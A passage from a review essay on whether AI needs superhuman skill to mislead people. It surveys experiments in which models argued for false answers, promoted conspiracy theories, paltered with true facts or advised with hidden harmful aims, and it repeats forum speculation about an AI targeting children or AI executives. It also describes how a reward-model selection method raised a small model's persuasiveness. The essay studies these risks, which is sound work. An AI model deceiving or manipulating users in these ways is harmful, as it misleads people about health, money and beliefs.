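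All the numbers on the scale are assumed, and the best human persuader could be anywhere on it. An answerer that argues better than every human might be at 3, with more than 99% of people within reach, or at 1, with only five-sixths within reach.

### Two arguments from online forums

*Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* makes this argument informally. It points to adults whose delusions current chatbots seem to have fed, concludes that some people can already be manipulated, and supposes that more typical people will become vulnerable as models improve. The essay also considers whom an AI would target if most adults proved too difficult. It suggests children, whom religions have historically targeted, and the heads of AI companies, because the industry selects for people who expect AI to turn out well and they are biased towards what they helped to create. These executives may be shrewd about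 most things and still be easy to manipulate about AI.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the most vulnerable people to typical ones, because it assumes that a stronger form of the same influence would work on everybody. In the comments on the LessWrong post *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, its author calls triggering psychosis in people prone to it a different class of problem from superhuman persuasion. If that is right, these cases are weak evidence of what a better model could do to people without that tendency.

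Another argument on these forums is that an AI could win over most people without surpassing the best human at any single approach. No salesman, politician or cult leader wins over everyone, but most people are susceptible to at least one of them. A system that combined all their skills, and knew which to use on whom, would therefore win over most people. Ten persuaders who each win over 20% of people would together win over 89% if their successes were independent. People who fall for one are probably more likely to fall for another, which would lower the figure.

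Sceptics also object that developers can't easily measure how persuasive a reply was, which makes it hard to train a model to persuade better. Researchers have trained models to be more persuasive, although mostly by measuring attitudes straight after a conversation. Some human methods of manipulation may not work for a chatbot. One reader of *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* observes that Charles Manson controlled followers with drugs and power games, which no list of arguments could replace.

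### Defences that do not fit on one scale

The formula gives each person a single number for each topic, but people have several kinds of defence. Expert knowledge is only one of them, and it doesn't protect against everything. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues from psychological evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. A dermatologist may know what melanoma looks like and still give too much weight to the first diagnosis on the screen. Other defences can also matter more than knowledge. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings got consumers a better outcome, but the chance to diagnose their own problem did not.

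One can repair the model by giving each person a separate defence against each method, such as false evidence, flattery or fear. The answerer then succeeds if any one of its methods beats the matching defence, even if the person resists all the others. The gap still matters, but one can no longer rank people simply from gullible to guarded. A commenter on *my brush with superhuman persuasion* similarly says the traits that make people easy to persuade probably depend on the AI's method.

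Trust is harder to fit in, because it links the two sides of the gap. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, trusting a very capable AI will normally be in a person's interest, and the question is whether they will notice when it is wrong, so the usual picture of a salesman talking someone into something is mistaken. An AI that keeps giving good answers therefore lowers its users' defences without trying to. If each unit of added ability also reduced the user's wariness by half a unit, the gap would grow one and a half times as fast as ability alone. This strengthens the case against a fixed threshold, since two equally able answerers can differ in how much trust they have earned. It also makes defences awkward to maximise, because someone who believes nothing a chatbot tells them is safe from its errors but gets no benefit from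 it, like the customers in Erlei's game who took the 1.6 and left their problem unsolved.

The match between answerer and questioner may matter more than how good either is overall. Another commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* expects the words that work for a large, frightening man to differ from those that work for a small child or an AI. One chatbot might do best with anxious patients and another with sceptical engineers, so that neither is more persuasive in general. Gausen argues that tests of a model alone cannot measure its influence, because influence also depends on the user, the length of the conversation and the setting. This dependence is a problem for the formula, which assumes that one number describes an answerer's ability on a topic, but a bigger problem for the fixed-threshold view, which relies on such a number to determine when an AI has passed the human level.

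### What the relative view predicts

The relative view can't be tested if researchers infer people's defences from whether a chatbot fooled them, because the view would then fit any result. Researchers can avoid this by measuring defences beforehand, for example with a test of knowledge about the topic. The view then makes three predictions that could turn out to be false.

If the gap between answerer and questioner determines the risk, answerers that are worse than human experts and persuaders should already mislead some people, and the share of people misled should rise gradually as the answerers improve. Researchers could test this by having a series of models, from weak to strong, argue for wrong answers and recording how often people accept them. If hardly anyone accepted a wrong answer until the models reached the human level, and a large share did soon afterwards, the fixed-threshold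 view would be the better description. The predicted gradual rise separates the views most clearly, because a defender of the threshold can also accept that some people are easier to fool than others.

The same answerer should have larger effects on questioners with weaker defences, but how much larger depends on the answerer's ability. If two groups have defences of −1 and 1, and k = 1, an answerer with an ability of 0 misleads 73% of the weaker group and 27% of the stronger one, a difference of 46 percentage points. An answerer at −4 misleads about 5% and 1%, and one at 4 misleads about 99% and 95%, so the difference is only about 4 points in both cases. A study that finds no difference between experts and beginners may therefore have used an answerer too weak to fool either group, or one strong enough to fool both. The overall share of people who accepted the wrong answers should distinguish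 these two possibilities.

Finally, raising people's defences should reduce the effect even with the same answerer. This is the best test of cause and effect, because researchers can randomly assign protection but not the knowledge people already have. They could give half the participants a reliable way to check answers, such as the navigation app that Balafoutas recommends to taxi passengers. They would also have to include correct answers, because a warning can make people more suspicious of all advice without helping them tell good from bad. If people who used a reliable check still accepted wrong answers as often as everyone else, the relative view would be mistaken about what protects them.

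## Whether an answerer must be better than people to mislead them

The relative view predicts that AI will mislead some people well before it reaches human level, and more of them as it improves. Nobody seems to have tested this with a full range of models, from weak to strong. But researchers have compared human and AI persuaders of very different abilities, and some of their experiments used questions with known right answers.

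### AI against trained and untrained people

AI beat champion debaters and other groups of people in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, which cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers began with 132 randomly chosen members of the public. To find naturally gifted persuaders, they ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth back. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy statements that everyone argued for, and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 conversations with the public there. In every group except the random one, the top performer won £1,000.

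| Persuaders | Shift they produced (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 95% confidence intervals for AI's lead includes zero. The lead in the last row is based on AI's result in the same experiment, while the leads in the other rows are based on AI's average over three experiments. Within a single experiment, AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 percentage points.

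None of the 275 human persuaders for whom the researchers estimated a separate effect matched the AI. The best of them, a coached debater, reached 9.9 pp, 4.0 below AI. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

A fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for this charity over seven years. Its canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that persuasion tests involve no real stakes, but a pound is a small sum, and giving it to a good cause is hardly against one's own interests.

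On this evidence, AI is superhuman at persuading strangers in text conversations. Gausen claims that AI systems were also "superhuman" at getting secrets out of people in deception games, where 16,000 participants had an incentive to keep their secrets from an AI.

The humans' results matter more to the dispute over thresholds than AI's lead. People with no training, practice or advance notice, working for £12 an hour, shifted opinions by 4.7 pp. That is about half of what coached champions achieved and more than a third of what AI achieved. Effects rise in fairly small steps from random members of the public to champions to AI, with no sign that persuasion only starts to work at high levels of skill.

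### The number of claims

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was held to their length and speed (a difference of 0.0 pp, −1.7 to 1.6). This implies that it still shifted opinions by roughly 9.7 pp, twice as much as random members of the public did. An AI that is no more persuasive than the best humans can therefore have most of the effect of one that outperforms them all.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI's advantage comes from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims without limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale where each doubling counts the same, accounted for 89% of the variation in effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and lifting the limits added 4.2 pp to AI's effect, so each doubling was worth around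 2.6 pp. Participants' ratings of their partner fit this explanation. The limits lowered ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much people had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell only about half as much.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasion. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they made fewer than five in total. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 pp, they should have done 3 or 4 pp worse than an AI making 12 claims, but they tied with it. They must have persuaded people more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones. The researchers also randomised who talked to whom, not how many claims people heard, so the link between claims and persuasion is partly correlational.

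Accuracy mattered little. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75% of the variation, compared with 89% for all claims, which suggests that the false ones contributed too. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot, and people's suspicion that their partner was making things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, an answerer can mislead them without exceptional rhetoric, just by making plausible statements, some of which are wrong.

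### Smaller and older models

Persuasive models don't have to be large or new. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested 19 models, which argued for positions on 707 British political issues in conversations with 76,977 people. One of the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, has eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and many models of about that size can run on a laptop. It moved opinions by about 6 percentage points, slightly more than random members of the public did in the later study, although the issues and participants differed.

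The researchers then made the small Llama model more persuasive. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, Llama wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised Llama's effect to about 9 percentage points, as good as or better than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. Llama did not achieve this alone, since the predictor was built from GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which requires no predictor during a conversation, produced no significant gain.

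Larger models tended to persuade better, but size predicted persuasiveness poorly among the most advanced ones. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and released about seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 percentage points. The newer one also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. An update can therefore make a model considerably more persuasive without changing its size, which makes it harder for developers to watch for the level of ability that the fixed-threshold view relies on.

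Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Telling them to "be as persuasive as you can" produced a shift of 8.3 pp, and telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 pp. More psychological approaches, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. But the emphasis on facts made the models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models run out of reliable facts and begin to use weaker material.

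AISI also cautions that the research did not show false claims to be more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of trying to say as much as possible. A company could therefore misinform its customers by building a chatbot to persuade them, even if it never asked the chatbot to lie.

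Earlier models were not more persuasive than people on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI ahead of human persuaders by 0.02 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.09), a unit based on how widely individual scores vary. That difference is practically nothing. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the models run from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. Results varied a good deal between studies. An analysis of five factors together suggested that conversation is one thing that helps AI, but it was based on only twelve results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn against reading much into it.

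A difference of zero means that AI and people persuaded about equally well, and people do persuade one another. So a company that took this meta-analysis as a sign that AI was still below the danger level would be assuming that human-level persuasion is harmless.

### Arguing for the wrong answer

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured misleading directly, using a ten-question quiz in which each question had one right and one wrong answer. They paid people for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when their partners chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner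 could be a person or an AI, and that the partner's advice might not help.

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the truth | Correct answers when it argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. When the human persuaders, who were ordinary online workers, argued for a falsehood, their partners got about 8 fewer answers right in every hundred. When Claude did, its partners got about 15 fewer right. The effect was roughly twice as large with AI, but persuaders of average human ability also misled people.

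Liu and colleagues ran a second study with DeepSeek v3, which overall was not significantly more persuasive than the humans in the first study. Yet when it argued for wrong answers, people answered only 57.8% of questions correctly, compared with 75.3% for people who worked alone. On the questions used in both studies, DeepSeek talked people into the wrong answer 35% of the time, compared with 28% for human persuaders. That difference is statistically significant, but the human results came from the earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to a human or to DeepSeek. DeepSeek was at most slightly better than an ordinary person at misleading people, but it still had a large effect on their accuracy.

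The quiz takers also learned to be careful. Claude was about 13 points more persuasive than the humans on the first question, but its lead shrank by about a point with each further question, almost entirely because of questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed at least 80% confident of the correct answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%, and there was no similar drop with human persuaders.

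This result is encouraging about human vigilance, but the quiz made learning easy. The questions came one after another, the advice was wrong about half the time, and the instructions had warned everyone that it might be wrong. People using an assistant that gives good advice nineteen times out of twenty would have few chances to learn from its mistakes.

### Conspiracy theories

Quiz answers may be easy to change because people have little attachment to them. The conspiracy experiments dealt with beliefs that people had brought with them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) expands that study to 3,996 Americans in four experiments. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, such as the idea that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. An automated fact-check rated 91%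 of these theories false. Participants then discussed the theory with an AI that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Average belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when the AI argued for it, and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. The largest changes were more often toward the truth, with 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place produced similar results (up 11.9, down 12.9), and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

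Costello and colleagues did not compare the AI with human persuaders, but the 19-model study allows a rough comparison. In that study, two versions of GPT-4o moved policy opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 percentage points. Elite debaters later had similar effects, 8.3 points before coaching and 9.7 after. So a model about as persuasive as the best humans was enough to make people more confident of things that weren't true.

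The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points (2.5 to 6.6), while the AI remained about as good at arguing against the theories. Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory but didn't really do so, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points on average in those conversations.

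When the AI followed the instruction, it still had about two-thirds of its usual effect. It could mislead people with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a practice known as *paltering*. Even without the instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11 or 12 points. Someone who checked every claim might therefore find nothing wrong and still come away with a false belief.

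Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes, from people who admitted the deception. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home usually has nobody to tell them it is false.

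The fourth experiment used newer models. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0 points because it mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was less capable than the others. Whether an AI misleads people depends a great deal on whether it is willing to, and a threshold based only on ability would miss this.

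Of the three models that complied, Claude made the fewest false claims (41%, against 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini) yet had the largest effect. The margins of error overlap, so Claude may not have been more persuasive, but the other two clearly gained no advantage from making more false claims.

People were more cautious about what they would say in public. The researchers asked them to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Among people who heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 pp. Among those who heard the case for it, the share rose by at most 9 pp, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Some people seem to have believed the AI enough to change their rating but not enough to support the theory publicly.

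### Advisers with hidden aims

An answerer can also mislead people about what to do. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people dilemmas about purchases or about emotional problems such as conflicts with others. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that did not exist or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One version of the adviser worked in the user's interest, a second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a set of manipulation tactics from psychology.

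In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the honest adviser, 42.3% with the hidden aim alone and 41.5% with the tactics added. In the financial dilemmas, the corresponding figures in the results section are 28.3%, 61.4% and 59.6%. The abstract instead gives 35.8% for the honest adviser and 62.3% for the hidden aim alone, but the hidden aim added at least 26 percentage points with either set of figures.

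The psychological tactics did not make people significantly more likely to switch to a harmful option. They may even have aroused suspicion. In the financial dilemmas, 29% of people who talked to the adviser with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only a hidden aim. Between 76% and 87% of people still found the manipulative advisers helpful, depending on the version and the type of dilemma. This fits badly with the idea that manipulation takes exceptional skill. If people assume an adviser is on their side, it may be able to mislead them with little more than a bad recommendation and a reason for it.

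The dilemmas were hypothetical, however, so participants who chose a bad product never had to pay for it. Sabour and colleagues also screened out people whose physical or mental health might make the conversations distressing, so the results are weak evidence about the people with most to lose.

The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues came closer to real stakes. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the United States) between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then stake a bonus on their plan, believing the bonus was real money. In the health task, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up part of a bonus for a trial of one. The benchmark for Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, was a set of one-sided information cards.

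The AI easily outdid the cards in finance, where more people changed their minds in the intended direction and more staked their bonus. In public policy, it changed more opinions than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but it did not increase donations. In health, the version that the researchers told not to deceive anyone was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view that people already leaned towards. The version told to manipulate people reversed more people's opinions than the cards did.

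The same model therefore did much better than a few printed arguments in one field and worse in another. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training may have made it stiff and repetitive on health, and that the health cards, which were presented as reviews from focus groups, may have been unusually convincing. Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure. If a threshold exists, it can't be the same level of ability for every subject and country.

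People changed their minds less when the AI appealed to fear and guilt, and more when it spoke ill of some other group. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to fear and guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

### Where the human level comes in

AI now persuades better than the best humans tested against it in text, but it did not need to be that good to mislead people. Ordinary online workers misled people in the quiz, and so did a model that was barely better than they were. The evidence so far supports the relative view's first prediction well. However, no experiment covered the whole range from models too weak to fool anyone to the strongest ones, so the evidence for a gradual rise comes from combining studies with different participants and questions.

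A defender of the fixed threshold still has two good replies. One is that these harms are small. Losing eight answers in a hundred on a quiz is not catastrophic, and opinions changed by a chat tend to drift back over the following months. The experiments can't refute this, because ethics committees don't allow researchers to ruin people's finances or health. But the defender must still explain why the harm would become serious at the human level in particular, since Claude was about twice as damaging in the quiz as human persuaders, which is a difference of degree.

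The other reply is that the threshold concerns errors no human can catch. None of these studies tests that claim, since the researchers always knew the quiz answers and could check what the AI had said. So the evidence counts against the view that AI is safe until it persuades better than people do, but leaves open whether a new kind of risk arises once people can no longer catch its errors.

The participants were also unusual in that almost all were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation and stayed to the end. A person who doesn't care about politics can close the window after one message, so persuasion probably has less effect in everyday life than in these studies. But someone who asks a chatbot about a lump or a debt has chosen the subject and badly wants an answer.

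Everyone was talking to a stranger, and only in text. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than their debaters were, and that people may be more persuasive face to face. They also disabled copying and pasting, so human persuaders could not use prepared material. These limits mainly affect the claim that AI is superhuman. If a trusted doctor is still more persuasive than AI, then AI managed to mislead people while being further below the best human persuaders than the table suggests.

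## Whether questioners who know more are harder to mislead

The relative view also predicts that the same answerer will mislead people with weak defences more often than people with strong ones. The evidence is mixed on whether knowledge of the subject, the most obvious defence, helps. Experienced doctors usually resist wrong advice better than beginners, though often still not well. In a large set of experiments with ordinary questioners, expertise made no detectable difference.

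### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people learn whether to trust an adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option puzzles about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. In one puzzle, participants had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a canoe floating there and drops it into the pool. It goes down, because the rock pushes aside its own weight in water while the canoe carries it, but only its own volume once it sinks. When the researchers tried out the puzzles on 90 students, only 19% got this one right, and average accuracy across all 30 was 47%.

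Participants then discussed five of their puzzles with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. In the last, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants chose the adviser's answer to that last puzzle after the discussion. A dash marks a condition the experiment did not include.

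| Experiment and adviser | Last puzzle | Feedback on earlier puzzles | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | Participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | Participant confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
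| 4, GPT-5 | Participant confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another person | Participant confident | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the third experiment, people who got no feedback followed the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time. They had answered the last puzzle correctly, with an average confidence of about 95%, and the adviser had just argued for four wrong answers in a row. Without feedback, people followed an adviser with a perfect record 38% of the time, so the adviser's record made no significant difference.

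In the earlier conversations of the same experiment, people without feedback could partly tell the AI's true answers from its false ones, accepting 81% of the true answers and 48% of the false ones when it disagreed with them. But resisting a false answer did not make them more suspicious of the next answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

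In the third experiment, researchers randomly chose which participants received feedback, so it also tested whether a better defence reduces the effect of the same answerer. When the adviser was always wrong, feedback reduced the share of people who followed it from 48% to 21%. But when the adviser had been right four times, feedback raised the share who accepted its first wrong answer from 38% to 67%. Feedback helps people match their trust to an adviser's record, which leaves them more exposed when a reliable adviser makes a mistake.

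Even with feedback, people were slow to stop relying on the AI. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still followed it on a puzzle they were unsure about. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or deceiving them. Trust in the AI seems to start high. In the fourth experiment, which used adults recruited online instead of students, GPT-5 won 83% of the first disagreements, before it had any record, while human advisers won 50%. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, though, and might have been more careful with money at stake.

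### Expertise and careful thought

Participants also rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher answered more puzzles correctly and were more confident, so the ratings had some validity. Yet they were no better at resisting the adviser, in any single subject or overall. In probability, those with higher ratings were, if anything, more often swayed by the adviser.

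*Need for cognition*, a person's inclination toward effortful thinking, was a better predictor. The adviser succeeded 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation that participants scored higher. It would therefore succeed about 8 points less often with a person one standard deviation above average than with a person one standard deviation below. That difference is modest compared with the 27-point effect of feedback against the always-wrong adviser. After correction for multiple tests, the link with changes in confidence remained significant, but the link with changes of answer narrowly missed significance.

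Knowing physics also doesn't obviously protect someone against flattery, the only tactic in the AI's opening message that predicted success. The odds that a person would end up agreeing were about two and a half times as high when the AI began with flattery. The flattery wasn't assigned at random, so it may not have been the cause.

A defender of the relative view can fairly reply that these people were not experts. The ratings are largely psychology students' self-ratings, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", while 19% were "none". The comparison is mostly between people who remember a little physics and people who remember almost none, and a physicist might do much better than either group.

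The choice of puzzles weakens the result further. Knowledge protects people mainly by making them right more often, and surer when they are right. But Jones and colleagues picked each person's puzzles according to their confidence and accuracy. In the first two experiments, strong and weak physics students both got a puzzle they were unsure about. In the third, both got one they had answered correctly and felt sure of. So the result shows that expertise adds little once people are about equally sure of their answers, but not that experts who use a chatbot freely come away with as many false beliefs as beginners. In the second experiment, expertise also had hardly any room to help, since about nine in ten people gave way.

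### When the truth has an advantage

Being right helped people resist the AI if they were also confident. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments and estimated how often the AI would win a disagreement. Among people who were 50% confident, it would win 82% of the time if they were right and 83% if they were wrong. Among people who were 90% confident, it would win 60% of the time if they were right and 77% if they were wrong, a difference of 17 percentage points.

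Confidence alone therefore made rather little difference. People who are confident and right probably have better reasons for their answer than people who are confident and wrong, so a false argument has more to overcome. People also seem to need a conversation to use such reasons. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. When it contradicted their own answer and they had no feedback, they accepted 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones.

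The advantage of truth still grew with people's confidence after the researchers excluded conversations in which the AI conceded. This makes another explanation less likely, that the AI argued badly for some falsehoods. The AI rarely conceded except on one puzzle, which asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half the size it will have on day 10. The answer is day 9, and when the researchers told the AI to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations.

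This supports the relative view more strongly than the ratings of expertise count against it. Someone who knows the answer to a particular question, and knows that they know it, is harder to mislead about it. But people seldom ask a chatbot questions they can already answer. Even on these puzzles, participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

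### AI's lead among informed people

In the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among more informed people (5.4 percentage points) than among the less informed (7.0). This difference could have arisen in two ways. For example, AI might shift both groups by 14 points, while human persuaders shift the less informed by 7.0 and the more informed by 8.6. Both groups would then be equally easy for AI to persuade. Or human persuaders might shift both groups by 7.0, while AI shifts the less informed by 14 and the more informed by only 12.4.

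People's initial opinions affected AI's lead more than their knowledge did. The lead was 8.7 percentage points among people relatively opposed to the statement beforehand (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 points among those relatively favourable (at the 75th). Some of this difference may arise because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement, not because they have better defences.

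Hackenburg and colleagues also divided participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics. AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 resulting groups. This suggests that AI's advantage doesn't depend on one unusually gullible kind of listener. The comparison doesn't show how easy each group is to persuade, since a group could resist both people and AI.

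### Doubt matters more than trust in AI

A person's attitude to AI might be a better guide than expertise to how easily AI can mislead them. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, with 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Participants considered two moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one they could pull a switch to divert it towards one person, and in the other they could push a man off a footbridge to stop it. They gave a judgement, watched a video of ChatGPT arguing for the opposite view, read the arguments aloud and judged again.

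About 32% of people reversed their judgement in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. Each extra point of difficulty they reported for a decision, on a five-point scale, raised the odds of reversal by just over 40% in both dilemmas. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds by 43% in the switch dilemma, and a similar trend in the footbridge dilemma was not quite significant. Neither general trust in AI nor previous use of a language model predicted reversal in either dilemma.

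In an experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), lowering people's general trust in AI did not reduce the influence of specific pieces of misinformation. A person can distrust AI in general and still find a particular argument convincing, especially when they have no firm view of their own.

Cognitive ability mattered only in the footbridge dilemma, where older people who changed their minds scored lower on nine of the ten parts of an intelligence test, including general knowledge, arithmetic and visual puzzles. Such a broad difference isn't evidence that knowledge in particular protects people. Older participants also changed their ratings more than younger ones in the switch dilemma, despite being more confident at the start. But only 12% of the older group had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the younger group, so the effects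 of age and unfamiliarity are hard to separate.

The study was small, and Tamura and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance or compare the AI's arguments with a person's. The dilemmas have no right answer, so people who changed their minds may have been responding sensibly to a good argument.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors are a better test of expertise than students who rate themselves, because doctors' training differs by years and their cases have right answers. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, although the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the product's credibility. Of the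 remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The same wrong suggestions misled the most experienced readers less, as the relative view predicts. But even these readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. A suggested rating from a source that had been right ten times was enough to cause this, without any skill in argument.

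Experience gave more complete protection in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, another simulation of breast imaging. Misleading estimates from a language model nearly halved early-stage radiology residents' accuracy on cancers. Advanced residents, who had completed a training rotation in breast imaging, did about as well with misleading estimates as with correct ones. Both groups had medical degrees, so the protection seems to have come from practice at the task itself, although the advanced residents were also further along in their training in other ways.

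Results in the wider literature are more mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians, ten of which examined whether expertise affects how clinicians act on AI advice. In five of the ten, experts followed the advice less often than others did, and the other five found no clear relationship. How often clinicians follow advice is a crude measure of how easily they are misled, because they should follow good advice. Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, and another reported the same of more self-confident clinicians. Most of the 45 studies used images or video, and only three used language models, so they provide little evidence about how a persuasive explanation would affect an expert.

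Expertise helps much less when the problem is unfamiliar. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 practising doctors decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, and saw immediately after each decision whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

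They gave the drug to 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern in members of the public.

Simple arithmetic shows why the doctors' own results could mislead them. At those treatment rates, the expected recovery rates are:

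- Labelled sensitive: 0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 65%
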